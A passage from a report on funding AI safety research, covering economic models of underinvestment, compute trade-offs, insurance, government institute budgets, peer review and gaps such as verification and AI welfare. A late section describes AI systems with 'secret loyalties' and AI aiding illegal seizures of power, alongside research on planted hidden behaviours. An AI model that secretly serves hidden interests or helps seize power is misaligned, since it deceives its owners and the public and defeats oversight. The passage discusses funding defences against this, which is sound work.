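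Economists who responded to the paper questioned other inputs. In *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, Danial Lashkari of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York pointed out that the costs of fighting Covid were well defined, while it is less clear what spending on AI risk would buy. For comparison, he put US spending on climate change at 0.6 to 1.2 per cent of GDP. He also doubted the survey of researchers because its wording may have influenced the answers. According to Joshua Gans in *i think we will be ok*, Yale economist Judith Chevalier looked at what society pays to guard against asteroids and concluded that it values a life at about $750,000.

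Using Chevalier's figure, the project in the worked example would be worth $255 billion to Americans instead of $3.4 trillion, which is still 255 times what it is worth to the company. The large gap between private and public benefit therefore doesn't depend on the exact value of a life, although the right level of spending does.

### Who should give up computing power

Safety research also needs compute, which a company could otherwise use to serve customers or to build stronger models through capability research. Gan uses an economic model to examine which of these two uses should be cut. The modelled company starts with 50 per cent of its compute in capability research, 5 per cent in safety research and 45 per cent serving customers. Over 18 months, its AI advances from automating programming to outperforming top human experts. The danger of losing control grows during this period, while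 safety research builds up knowledge that reduces all later danger.

Taking compute for safety research from customers gives them less service now but doesn't slow the technology. Taking it from capability research gives safety researchers more time before each new level of capability, but customers wait longer for better models and for the compute that becomes free once the research is finished. In Gan's main scenario, moving one percentage point of compute from capability research to safety reduces the danger 25 per cent more than taking it from customers, but it can also leave customers worse off.

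Where the compute for extra safety work should come from depends on how much of the company's compute customers will be able to use after the 18 months. If that share is more than 63.5 per cent, Gan finds that customers should give up all the compute needed. If it is less, capability research should give up some too. He also finds that safety work should come early, because knowledge gained at the start protects against more of the danger. The drop in the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 per cent depends on this timing. With a constant safety share and the same total loss to customers, the chance would fall only to 58 per cent.

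Gan then compares the model with Anthropic's accounts. In the first half of 2026, at least 73 per cent of the company's compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers. In the model, once capability research takes more than 64 per cent of compute, a company loses less by taking compute for safety from that research than from customers, however much customers can use later. Gan therefore concludes that Anthropic should slow its capability work to make room for safety. But the 73 per cent also includes free users, internal use and some safety work, so capability research's share could be below 64 per cent.

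The conclusion also depends on how customers value extra service. Under different assumptions about this, the 63.5 per cent threshold can fall to 36.5 per cent or rise above 100 per cent, in which case capability research should always contribute. The model includes only one company and represents its rivals by a deadline, so it can't show whether the rivals would speed up if that company slowed down. The initial 75 per cent chance of catastrophe comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and not from data.

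Even with these limits, the model shows why a company might resist extra safety work. The work would reduce either its revenue or its lead, and most of the added protection would go to other people. In September 2026, six AI and chip companies signed a White House accord that commits them to monitor the capabilities and alignment of their models. Gan notes that the accord does not specify an amount of compute for safety research.

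### What customers already pay for

One reply to the underinvestment argument is that unsafe products sell badly. A bank won't let a chatbot that invents transactions handle customers' accounts, so a company that fixes the problem can win the bank's business. In *AI Governance through Markets*, Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025) expect companies that reduce risk to attract investors and win contracts more easily, which would lead competitors to copy them.

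Trout accepts this for frequent, visible failures and thinks there is little case for government intervention there, but rare disasters are different. A customer can see whether a chatbot makes things up, but not whether its developer has cut the chance of a catastrophe from one in 1,000 to one in 2,000. Even a customer who could see this would have little reason to pay extra, because the protection would also cover everyone else.

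Trout finds some support for this distinction in the survey of AI researchers that Jones used. About 70 per cent of respondents wanted safety research to have more priority, but fewer chose "much more" priority when the examples included everyday problems such as biased decisions. This suggests that researchers see catastrophic risks as especially neglected, although the survey measured their opinions rather than what companies spend.

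A related reply is that much safety research improves products, which gives companies a reason to fund it themselves. Training models on people's ratings of their answers made chatbots easier to control and more useful, and companies have refined the technique extensively at their own expense. A donor who paid for more of this work would probably add little to safety and might speed up AI development, since it also makes models more capable.

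Both replies are right about a large part of safety work, which narrows the case for outside funding. That case is strongest for research that makes a catastrophe less likely without improving next year's product, but funders may struggle to identify such research. In Gan's simulations, uncertainty about whether safety work also advances capabilities harmed a regulator's plan more than uncertainty about how productive safety research is.

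### Whether more money would make AI safer

Even if companies spend too little on safety in theory, extra money might achieve nothing. Gans says the only known way to deal with the risk from superintelligent AI is to slow its development drastically, which he doesn't expect because AI is too valuable. If he is right, research grants can't do much about the largest risks.

In the worked example, a grant would need to reduce the risk only slightly to be worthwhile. At $10 million a life, $1 billion of research is worth its cost to Americans alone if it cuts the chance of everyone dying by one in 3.4 million. At Chevalier's $750,000 a life, the cut would need to be about one in 255,000. A cut of that size for each billion dollars would justify what donors now give the field.

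But nobody can measure a change of one in 3.4 million, and almost any project could claim to achieve it. The same arithmetic applies to research that does harm. If a project brought dangerous systems forward slightly and raised the risk by one in a million, its harm would be more than three times as large as the successful project's benefit. Whether a project raises or lowers the risk therefore matters at least as much as the size of its effect.

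Jones's model is a poor guide to spending at today's scale. Jones assumes that spending a full year's GDP, about $31 trillion in the United States, would remove only half of the removable risk, and that the first billion dollars removes hardly more than a later billion. If a few cheap and effective projects still lack funding, the first few billion could do far more than he assumes. If the field lacks people who can carry out good projects, as Coefficient Giving reports, the next billion might do less. Jones chose the figure for effectiveness without evidence from research projects, so the model can't show how much the next billion would achieve.

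### Liability, insurance and regulation

Governments could also make companies pay for the harm they cause. If a developer expects to pay for every dollar of damage, it has a reason to fund any safety work that costs less than the damage it prevents. It also knows its own systems better than a grantmaker does. Liability may well work better than grants for accidents whose damages a company can afford to pay.

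Liability works less well for the largest disasters, because a court can't collect more than the company has, and no court would exist after a catastrophe that killed everyone. It also leaves the problem of spillovers, because it doesn't reward a company for publishing a safety method that prevents a rival's accident.

Compulsory insurance could help with both problems. An insurer that has to pay for disasters has a reason to inspect its customers, charge careless ones more and fund research that reduces claims. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI risks, proposes requiring the leading developers to buy insurance against catastrophes, ideally from one mutual insurer that they own together. Competing insurers have a spillover problem of their own, because after one insurer makes a customer safer, a rival can offer that customer a lower price. With a mutual, the developers would share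 the cost of the research and its results.

Trout's model is the American nuclear industry. In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, and the public backlash hurt every nuclear company. The industry then set up an institute to inspect its plants, and companies must belong to it to buy a policy from the industry's mutual insurer. Trout regards this as an unusually successful case of companies policing one another. But he admits that plant operators already had liability insurance from a conventional insurer before the accident, so insurance alone did not prevent it. The threat of government regulation probably helped the later system work.

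AI is harder to insure than a nuclear reactor. Tomei and colleagues note that insurers can't easily inspect how a model reaches its decisions, and that many businesses rely on the same few models, so one fault could cause losses across whole industries. Trout finds that insurers price the disasters they have thought of reasonably well, but can badly misprice kinds they have not imagined, as they did with terrorism before September 2001. Extinction can't be insured against, but insurance could still reduce the risk of it indirectly if the precautions that prevent a $10 billion disaster also help prevent a much larger one.

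Tomei and colleagues also hope investors will reward safer companies. They calculate that 1 per cent of the money held by large funds would be about $330 billion, far more than philanthropy has given. But an investor who buys shares in a careful AI company is not paying for research, and the company may spend the money on anything. Tomei and colleagues say the two sums are not comparable.

Regulation can do more, because a government can require precautions before anyone is hurt. It could order companies to run certain tests or reserve some of their compute for safety. Jones raises the possibility of taxing GPUs, the chips that train and run most AI models, to fund safety research. A rule that applied to every company would also reduce companies' fear of falling behind rivals, at least within one country. But regulators can only require tests that exist, and someone has to pay for the research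 that produces them. Regulators would also need a way to stop companies from relabelling ordinary product work as safety research.

These policies could therefore replace grants for much applied work, especially if governments made developers liable for accidents whether or not they had been careless. They are less likely to produce new approaches. Trout doesn't expect insurers to pay for research into speculative ways of building AI, because it wouldn't reduce claims from the systems their customers already run. He calls public grants "essential" for exploratory research.

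## How governments fund research and choose what to fund

Public money for AI research in the United States starts with a goal that the president sets, then passes through Congress, a research agency and usually a group of outside reviewers before it reaches a laboratory. People at each stage can change what the money pays for, and the process can take two years.

### From a national goal to a grant

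The current goal, to secure American leadership in AI, comes from the AI Action Plan, which the White House released in July 2025. Agencies write their budget requests to fit it. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) describes the process at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the agency that houses CAISI. NIST first aligns its request with the priorities of its parent, the Commerce Department, and then with those of the White House. The president sends a budget to Congress, where the House and Senate each write a version and then negotiate a single one. In June 2026 NIST was already starting on its request for fiscal 2028, which begins in October 2027.

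Once an agency has its money, it can publish a call for proposals. In 2023 the National Science Foundation (NSF), which pays for much of the basic research at American universities, sought proposals for machine-learning systems that could be shown with high confidence to be safe. Open Philanthropy helped to fund the $20 million programme. Outside scientists judged each proposal's scientific merit and its likely benefit to society. An NSF programme officer then weighed the reviews and recommended which proposals to fund. The NSF could choose only among teams that applied, and a team with a good idea on another subject had no reason to apply.

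Congress can also fund specific projects without a competition. Of the $1.85 billion that NIST received for 2026, $663 million was for local projects that members of Congress had requested, including construction outside NIST. That is more than sixty times what CAISI received.

Governments also spend research money on their own staff. When CAISI's employees test a model, officials choose the question and can keep the answer secret. A grant pays someone outside government, who usually designs the study and publishes the results. Both kinds of spending can make AI safer, but an AI institute with a large budget may spend little of it on outside researchers.

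*Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (Egan, Michaels and Withers), a proposal from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), suggests giving CAISI $59.2 million a year. This would include $34.2 million for 100 employees and $5 million for compute. The remaining $20 million would cover contracts, grants, events and travel, so at most about a third of the budget could reach outside researchers. The compute budget is small by industry standards and would last little more than an hour at the rate Anthropic was spending in the third quarter of 2026.

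### What the United States spends

The US federal government spent about $3.3 billion on non-defence AI research in fiscal 2025, according to *Innovation Lightbulb*, from the think tank CSIS. That was about a fifth of the $16 billion a national commission had recommended in 2021 for fiscal 2025, and about a tenth of the $32 billion it had recommended for 2026. The $3.3 billion covers AI research of every kind, and the share for safety could be very small.

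CSIS argues that public research brings in private money instead of crowding it out, because governments pay for early ideas that companies later turn into products. It says companies get little short-term return from research on cybersecurity, privacy and interpretability (the study of how a model reaches its outputs). Its main evidence is that American agencies funded early chatbots and neural networks decades before companies took over. This history is a good argument for public funding of basic research, but weaker evidence that another public dollar would attract private money today, when companies already invest hundreds of billions of dollars in AI.

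CAISI receives a tiny part of the public total. For 2026 Congress told NIST to spend at least $55 million on AI research and measurement, and up to $10 million through CAISI, according to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 appropriations tech funding in commerce justice and science bill*. Congress had set the same $10 million limit for 2024, when the institute was new, and extended that year's funding into 2025. The institute also won $10 million in 2024 from a federal fund for modernising government technology, but agencies usually have to repay that fund within five years.

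The administration has asked to raise CAISI's budget from $11 million in 2026, by NIST's figure, to $28 million in 2027. According to Gates and Szakal, the increase is meant to speed up innovation, widen adoption of American AI abroad, and secure "technological and marketplace dominance over foreign competitors". CAISI would use the money to test commercial models for cyber, chemical and biological threats, examine China's frontier models, and assess how fast AI is progressing.

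A test that shows whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon may protect people everywhere, even if the government's reason for funding it is to help American companies. NIST's stated reason would matter more if officials had to choose between that test and a study with no commercial or military use. The increase would also come while the rest of the agency shrinks. The request would cut NIST's laboratory programmes from $843.9 million to $729.2 million, and the House's version would cut them slightly further.

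Supporters of a larger budget often use the same national argument. In April 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 25 other organisations, including safety groups, universities and software companies, asked Congress to increase funding for NIST and CAISI. They mentioned protecting the public from harm, but argued mainly that the money would preserve America's technological lead.

CAISI's longer-term budget is unsettled. A bipartisan House draft from June 2026 would authorise $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the draft covers three years and would let CAISI pay technical experts more than the usual government limits. The draft would also override state AI laws for three years (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state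 laws for 3 years*), a provision that immediately drew opposition.

A narrower bill, which would authorise only $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, has advanced further in Congress. The House science committee approved it unanimously in June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, offered an amendment to raise the figure to $100 million but withdrew it, saying it was not yet possible to know how much CAISI needed. Neither proposal would itself provide any money, because an authorisation only permits a level of spending and a separate appropriations act has to supply the funds.

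Congress had not passed that act for 2027 by 19 November 2026, seven weeks into the fiscal year. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its science bill only on 12 November, and a stopgap law was funding the agencies until 11 December. Stopgap laws generally hold agencies at the previous year's level, so CAISI could not yet count on its increase.

The proposals for NSF are very far apart:

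| NSF budget | Amount |
|---|---|
| 2026, enacted | $8.75bn |
| 2027, president's request | $3.96bn |
| 2027, House bill | $7.0bn |
| 2027, Senate bill | $8.83bn |

The figures come from *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*, by the advocacy group Stand Up for Science Foundation. The president's request would concentrate the remaining money on AI, quantum computing and the Genesis Mission, a programme to use AI for scientific discovery. AI researchers might therefore lose less than others. But the request would also close NSF's social science directorate, which could hurt research on how people and institutions respond to AI. The Senate committee rejects the closure. The House bill neither supports nor rejects it, according to COSSA's *FY 2027 House CJS Appropriations Analysis* (2026).

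Even an appropriation doesn't guarantee a grant. At a hearing in July 2026, lawmakers asked the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, about nearly $1 billion in NSF grants that the government had held up, and he said he wasn't aware of the details. He told the same hearing that agencies would put $5 billion into using AI to make scientific discoveries, which is a different aim from making AI safe (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*).

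The government can also support researchers by giving them compute. The National AI Research Resource, which began as a pilot in 2024, gives academics access to computing power and data. The House science committee voted 29 to 0 in June to put it into law. Obernolte worried that advanced research might otherwise happen only inside large companies.

Defence agencies pay for some related research because they need military AI to work under attack. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran a programme called GARD on inputs that deceive AI systems, such as a pattern that makes a camera misidentify a vehicle. A newer programme, SABER, pays teams to find weaknesses in battlefield AI by attacking it. IARPA, the equivalent agency for the intelligence services, funded research on detecting hidden behaviours that attackers plant in models. These programmes serve narrow national purposes, but their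 results can be useful to others. For example, GARD's researchers published testing tools that anyone can use.

DARPA also selects research differently from NSF. Its programme managers, who usually stay for only a few years, design a programme around a technical goal and have wide discretion over which teams join. A manager can back an idea that a panel would find too risky, but a good proposal may go unfunded there if no manager cares about its subject.

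### The new names of the US and UK institutes

Both countries removed the word "safety" from their institutes' names in 2025. The United Kingdom acted first, renaming the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February. The government said the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as the use of AI to develop chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks, or enable fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The institute kept studying how people might lose control of advanced systems, and it later led the Alignment Project, a fund for outside alignment research.

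In the United States, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in mid-2025. Axios' *Senators revive bipartisan AI innovation bill* (2026) describes the change as reflecting the administration's new direction. The House Science Committee's *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), which the committee has approved, would change the name again, to the Center for AI Security and Innovation. It gives the centre's purpose as ensuring "continued United States leadership" in developing and evaluating AI.

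The emphasis on competitiveness is not entirely new, since the institute has always been part of NIST, whose official mission is to promote "U.S. innovation and industrial competitiveness" (House Science Committee, 2026). Its planned tests for cyber and biological threats would also have fit its old name. The reasons officials give for the work have changed more than the work itself, which could affect what they protect from cuts if money runs short.

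In March 2025, Wired reported that NIST had also sent new terms for research agreements to members of a consortium that worked with the US institute. The new terms dropped earlier requests for expertise in AI safety, responsible AI and fairness, and asked members to prioritise reducing "ideological bias". Agreements of this type let an agency share staff and equipment with a partner but not pay it, so the change took away no grants, although some accounts treat it as a cut in funding for safety research. It did show researchers which subjects the agency now favoured.

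### What other countries fund

Governments started their AI institutes with very different budgets and tasks. The table shows what the Centre for Future Generations found in 2024 in *The global AI safety institute network, explained*.

| Institution | Early funding | Main tasks |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Safety Institute | £100m | Testing models, safety research |
| EU AI Office | €46.5m | Enforcing the EU's AI law, testing models |
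| Canada's institute | C$50m over five years | Not yet announced in detail |
| Singapore's Digital Trust Centre | S$50m | Testing, safer model design |
| US AI Safety Institute | $10m | Testing models, standards |
| Japan's AI Safety Institute | Unclear | Evaluation methods, possible standards |

The British government also promised to maintain its institute's yearly funding until 2030. In 2024, the institute announced £8.5 million for outside research on how to protect society from AI's wider effects, with grants of up to £200,000 in the first round. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which the government created to fund risky science, put £59 million into a programme on AI systems with mathematical safety guarantees. Each ARIA programme has a director who designs it and chooses the teams, much like a DARPA manager.

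Canada's AI safety institute divides its work between two research organisations. CIFAR runs projects that scientists propose, while the National Research Council runs projects that government officials request. The institute received C$50 million, only about 2 per cent of a national C$2.4 billion AI package that went mostly to computing infrastructure.

The EU's AI Office is unusual in that it both tests models and enforces the law. It can demand information that other institutes have to ask for. But the Centre for Future Generations warns that this double role could make it harder to win companies' trust, since a company may share less with an office that can punish it. Most EU research grants come from a separate programme, Horizon Europe, which typically funds teams from several countries and has broad aims that include European competitiveness.

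Before Germany approved its institute, its research ministry supported AI centres at universities, and a government cybersecurity agency commissioned projects for the interior and defence ministries. Japan placed its institute inside an agency that promotes information technology, and much of the institute's early work was writing guides to help companies test their own systems.

China took a different route in February 2025, when several universities, laboratories and state-linked research bodies formed the China AI Safety and Development Association. Its early role was mainly to represent China in discussions with foreign institutes. It is a network of existing organisations, so its formation is poor evidence of how much China spends on safety research.

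Comparing these budgets directly would be misleading, because some cover one year and others several, and the EU's also pays for enforcing a law. The governments' stated aims are more alike. They want safe AI, but most pursue it alongside economic growth, national security or influence over international standards.

### How well reviewers choose

Most of the evidence on how well peer review works comes from outside AI, especially from medicine. In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, Elizabeth Pier and colleagues (2018) recreated the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) review process, with 43 reviewers assessing 25 real applications for cancer research. On average, two reviewers' scores for the same application were no closer than scores for different applications. An applicant's result may therefore have depended more on who reviewed the proposal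 than on its content.

That result is weaker evidence against peer review than it first appears, because all 25 applications had eventually won funding, so the reviewers were comparing good proposals with other good ones. They might have agreed much more often about bad proposals. In *Big names or big ideas*, Danielle Li and Leila Agha (2015) studied more than 130,000 NIH grants and found that those with better reviewer scores went on to produce more publications and citations. A score one standard deviation worse was associated with 15 per cent fewer citations. Peer review is probably better at removing weak proposals than at ranking the strong ones near the funding line.

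It may also work against research that combines several fields. *Interdisciplinary research has consistently lower funding success*, by Lindell Bromham, Russell Dinnage and Xia Hua (2016), examined 18,476 proposals, both funded and unfunded, submitted to an Australian Research Council programme over five years. Applicants had labelled each proposal with its research fields, and the more distant those fields were from one another, the less likely the proposal was to win funding. The pattern held after the researchers accounted for the main field, the number of collaborators and the type of institution.

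Bromham and her colleagues had no independent measure of quality, so the interdisciplinary proposals may have been weaker on average. The finding is still a concern for AI safety, where a project may combine machine learning with security, economics or philosophy. Each reviewer may see the faults in the part they know best and miss the value of the combination.

The US administration has also criticised peer review, and has proposed a rule that would let political appointees, instead of peer reviewers, choose which proposals receive federal grants. Kratsios said fewer applicants were proposing groundbreaking or unconventional ideas. Thousands of scientists, including several Nobel laureates, have criticised the rule. The Australian study partly supports the worry that reviewers penalise unusual work, but it doesn't show that appointees would choose better. Appointees would also have a stronger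 reason than peer reviewers to favour the administration's current goals.

In *Where Can Federal AI R&D Funding Go the Furthest?*, Watney (2023) suggested to Congress the smaller change of adding technical experts from industry to review panels. These experts might notice practical problems that academics miss. They could also have a stake in which projects win, so an agency would need clear conflict-of-interest rules.

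### How long a grant takes

NSF aims to tell most applicants its decision within six months. Horizon Europe's target is eight months from the deadline to a signed grant. Writing the proposals takes time too. *On the time spent preparing grant proposals* (Danielle Herbert and colleagues, 2013) estimated that Australian scientists spent 550 working years preparing 3,727 applications to one medical funding round. About four-fifths of the applications failed.

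The budget process adds much more time. Suppose an agency starts planning a new programme in June 2026 for the fiscal year that begins in October 2027. If Congress passes the budget on time, and the call for proposals and review then take eight months, the first researchers get their money in June 2028, two years after planning began. By then, AI models would be able to finish hacking tasks eight times as long at the slower rate of growth that government evaluators estimated, and more than thirty times as long at the faster one. A call written around today's models could be out of date before the research starts.

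Governments can act faster when they already have the money. NSF opened its 2023 call for safety proposals early in the year and announced $10.9 million in awards that October. The British institute published its first progress report 81 days after its founding, largely because it could hire experts without first running a competition. But this speed mostly helps a government's own research, and outside researchers still have to wait for a call.

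### The case for government leadership

The usual argument for putting governments in charge is that they are responsible for public safety. Egan and colleagues call AI risk "a public problem in private hands", because the government has the duty to protect the country while companies have most of the technical knowledge. Unlike companies and donors, governments also answer to voters.

Governments also have knowledge that nobody else can legally obtain. A company can test whether its model answers questions about nuclear physics, but it may not know which answers would help someone build a weapon, because that information is classified. Anthropic has worked with the US National Nuclear Security Administration since early 2024 to assess this risk. A private donor could not fund an equivalent test without the government's cooperation.

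Governments also have the legal authority to make companies report on their systems' capabilities and safety, which grantmakers can only ask them to do. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, Google agreed to publish information about its systems' capabilities. After releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025, it took more than a month to publish a full safety evaluation. Egan and colleagues want officials to prepare a plan for compulsory testing in case voluntary arrangements fail.

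Governments could also provide far more money. Watney proposed an effort on the scale of the Human Genome Project to understand how AI models work internally. If a tenth of the $3.3 billion a year the US government spends on non-defence AI research went to safety, that would be $330 million, more than half of what the main donors gave in 2025. Governments can promise money for longer too, as Britain and Canada have done.

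These advantages help only if governments use them, and the American record is mixed. CAISI's budget is small, and in most years Congress has to decide on it again. In 2025 the Senate considered giving it only $6 million for the following year. Egan and colleagues assume a salary of $190,000 for each employee, which is close to the top of the normal federal scale but may not attract people AI companies also want to hire. A government that can't hire enough experts may struggle both to do its own research and to judge other people's.

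The Cyber Safety Review Board shows both the promise and the weakness of public authority. This US government board investigated a 2023 attack in which Chinese hackers entered American officials' email accounts through Microsoft's systems. It publicly blamed a series of avoidable errors by Microsoft, which had published a mistaken explanation of the attack. But the board couldn't force companies to hand over information, and it completed only three major investigations. The new administration dismissed its members in early 2025, while the board was investigating another Chinese attack.

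Egan and colleagues propose a similar board for AI, with full-time members and the power to demand evidence. The board would help the government learn from accidents, but it would not by itself fund the research needed to prevent them. Their case for government leadership rests mainly on American national security, so it is strongest for classified testing and responses to attacks, and weaker for basic research whose benefits would be spread across many countries. Their own report relied on private money from the charitable organisation Founders Pledge.

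## Research that national agendas tend to leave out

Governments could spend far more on AI safety and still leave useful research unfunded. Officials choose projects that serve their own country's voters, security and industry, so they may pass over work that would benefit the world as a whole. If so, some research would still need private money.

### Why a government might pass over a project

Officials have reasons to avoid several kinds of research:

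- Some research mainly benefits people abroad, who can't vote for the government that pays for it.
- Some needs cooperation with a rival country, which can look weak at home and may expose secrets.
- Some might slow down national companies, for example by showing that their products need more testing.
- Some examines how governments could misuse AI, so officials would be paying for a study of the danger they themselves pose.
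- Some is so speculative that an official would struggle to defend it to reviewers or voters.

In October 2026, the United States and 16 other countries, including Germany, Japan and South Korea, endorsed the Kyoto Vision, a shared plan for government research. It aims to use "Super Intelligence" to speed up scientific discovery and to give researchers more access to advanced computing (IANS, *US, 16 nations back 'super intelligence' push*, 2026). *17 countries set out AI priorities for government science research* (Daws, 2026) lists the plan's priorities as data access, computing and integrity. Governments can cooperate on AI research, but these are mostly goals that each country already had for its own science and industry.

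A lot of safety research still fits national goals. The Federation of American Scientists wants the US government to fund work on making AI reliable and secure because it would help American AI spread abroad. The case for private funding is strongest for research that nobody can tie to a national goal in this way.

### Weisbrod's theory of non-profits

The economist Burton Weisbrod explained why non-profits provide public goods that governments could provide instead. His *Toward a Theory of the Voluntary Non-Profit Sector in a Three-Sector Economy* (1972) begins with taxpayers who want different amounts of a public good but must all accept the same amount. He published the theory in 1975, and it became a foundation of the economics of non-profits.

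Suppose seven taxpayers share the cost of a research programme equally, and at that price they want it to fund 0, 0, 1, 2, 4, 6 and 10 projects. If the government funds two, the number the middle voter wants, the programme stays at two because a proposal to fund either one or three would lose by four votes to three. If the middle voter wanted none, the government would fund none, even though three of the seven would be willing to pay for some.

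Voters who want more can move elsewhere, form a local government, buy a private substitute or give to a non-profit. A shipowner who wants more lighthouses can install radar, and a homeowner who wants a better fire service can install sprinklers, but these mainly protect the buyer. Against AI risks, a bank can buy better cyber defences for itself, but it can't buy protection from a worldwide catastrophe or move out of its reach, so donating is one of the few options left.

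Weisbrod expected non-profits to provide a new public good before governments did, because a minority usually wants it before a majority does. In sixteenth-century England, when the state provided few civilian services, private charity paid for schools, hospitals, bridges and fire-fighting equipment. He offered such examples as suggestive evidence, not proof. Donors likewise supported AI safety research for well over a decade before governments became significant funders.

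The theory also explains why governments subsidise donations. In the example, the middle voter would get some benefit from a third project, but less than a full share of its cost. A majority might therefore agree to pay part of the cost through a tax deduction. If a donor taxed at 40 per cent makes a deductible gift of $100, the donor gives up only $60 and the government loses $40 in tax. So taxpayers may be helping to pay for research that their governments did not choose.

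Weisbrod's theory is about disagreements among a country's own voters. Extending it to people abroad makes the argument stronger, because they have no vote at all. But non-profits provide what their donors want, which may not be what other people need most. Salamon and Toepler (2015) also object that theories based on government and market failures have obscured how naturally non-profits and governments work together. Open Philanthropy's contribution to the NSF's safety programme is one example of such cooperation. A gap in public funding may therefore be a reason for a joint programme, not necessarily a separate private one.

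### Verifying an international agreement

Suppose the United States and China agreed to limit the computing power that either could use to train new models. Each would want proof that the other was complying, but neither would want foreign inspectors to examine its best models.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) describes trusted chips that could report who was running what, where, and with how much computing power, without revealing confidential information. Researchers still have to make these tools efficient and fit them into existing data centres.

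According to *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), checking whether AI in data centres follows agreed rules looks possible within a few years, given a serious effort. One plan would put special-purpose hardware in data centres and build a separate data centre, inspected by both sides, to run checks without exposing secrets. Detailed rules for AI in mobile devices such as weapons would face much greater political obstacles.

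Chatham House gives reasons why the United States and China, the two leading AI powers, might not pay for this work. The United States has little reason to restrict its companies by treaty when it can regulate them at home, and China can't accept rules that give outsiders access to confidential models and training methods. China's objection is also a reason to do the research, because hardware that proved compliance without such access would largely resolve it.

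Governments paid for much of the technology they used to verify nuclear agreements, and *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* cites this precedent in calling for similar tools for AI. So states will fund verification when they want an agreement. For AI, many public calls are still for governments to begin this work. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to control the pace of automated AI research through international coordination. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, then recommended that American officials use their AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures. It also wants countries with AI institutes to develop the technical capacity together.

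*23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* supports verification, along with a plan to extend America's lead over China, partly to gain leverage in negotiations. Verification research can therefore fit a national agenda if officials see it as preparation for those negotiations. Countries without a leading AI company may find this research even easier to support. The Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust* argues that Australia could provide the verification that AI arms control needs.

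For now, private funders and non-profits do some of the early work. Jaan Tallinn includes hardware-level controls on AI among his funding priorities. In November 2026 the Safe AI Forum, a non-profit, published a paper by Chinese and Western researchers on how their countries might cooperate. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) draw on the two countries' past cooperation to examine what is possible.

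Timing is probably the best reason for private funders to support verification research. Chatham House expects strong international rules to emerge only after a crisis, if at all. If a government waited until then to fund verification, it would need the hardware years before the hardware was ready.

### Unofficial talks between experts

Diplomats call unofficial meetings between experts or retired officials from different countries "track 2" talks. Founders Pledge's *How philanthropists can help slow the race to dangerous AI* argues that such talks can prevent countries from racing against a threat that doesn't exist. In the 1950s, American experts believed the Soviet Union had built a large stockpile of long-range nuclear missiles, and the United States hurried to build its own. A 1961 intelligence estimate found that the Soviet Union had only four, compared with about forty in the United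 States.

During the Cold War, scientists from both sides met at the Pugwash Conferences. Founders Pledge credits these meetings with helping to produce several arms control treaties, including the 1972 treaty on missile defences. Nobody can know whether governments would have reached the same agreements without them.

A government may hesitate to fund similar talks about AI because its money would make them look official, and its diplomats may be too busy with immediate problems. Still, the United States and China held official talks on AI in Geneva in 2024, and Singapore's government organised the May 2026 meeting behind the Singapore Consensus, which brought together experts from both countries. A third country may be able to host talks that neither rival would want to sponsor.

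Founders Pledge gave $100,000 for talks on military AI between American and Chinese experts, organised by the Brookings Institution. It gave another €115,000 for talks in Thailand on AI and biological weapons, which INHR organised with a Chinese partner, CACDA. Together, these grants cost less than employing one person for a year under the CAISI budget that Egan and colleagues proposed. Any large government could afford them, so a lack of public money can't explain why donors had to pay.

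The talks also carry risks. Participants may lie, spy for their governments or face arrest, and news of a rival's progress could make a country race harder. Founders Pledge replies that countries usually assume the worst when they know little. That fits the missile example, where the rival was behind, but accurate information could still intensify a race if the rival were ahead.

### AI-enabled seizure of power by officials

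A leader who wants to seize power illegally needs soldiers, police and civil servants to obey. AI systems could eventually do much of this work, and the systems would refuse an illegal order only if someone had built them to. A system might also have a "secret loyalty", meaning it appears to serve its owner or the public while secretly advancing someone else's interests.

Government officials have a conflict of interest in funding research on preventing coups. The non-profit Forethought studies this risk with private money. In its *2025 Fundraiser* (2025), Forethought asked for $3.9 million to expand and to continue its work until June 2027. Only part of that would go towards preventing coups, because the total also covered its other work, including research on rights for digital beings and the governance of space. Forethought planned to support technical research on detecting secret loyalties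 and to help AI companies add safeguards. Longview and Coefficient Giving had both recommended it to other donors.

Governments have already paid for some related technical work. IARPA's research on hidden behaviours that attackers plant in AI models could also help find secret loyalties, because both tasks involve looking for behaviour that a model does not normally show. The main difference is whom the researchers suspect. An intelligence agency has good reason to look for loyalties planted by foreign spies, but its tests offer little protection against one planted by its own director.

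The branches of a government can also have different interests, so a legislature could fund research on abuses by the executive. One country could fund research that protects people in another. Private money is therefore most valuable where legislatures and courts are weak, although donors may find it hardest to work there. Some private funders would have a similar conflict of interest if they paid for research on how an AI company's leaders might seize power.

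### The possible welfare of AI systems

Some researchers ask whether AI systems could have experiences that matter morally, such as suffering. Governments have several reasons not to fund this work. AI systems don't vote, scientists disagree about what consciousness is, and a positive answer could lead to restrictions on a valuable industry. AI companies also have a conflict of interest, because they own the systems and sell their labour.

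Public grants for AI welfare are hard to find, although governments have long funded research on consciousness in people and animals, some of which is relevant. Longview runs a fund for work on digital minds, Macroscopic includes AI welfare among its priorities, and Forethought planned to explore digital rights.

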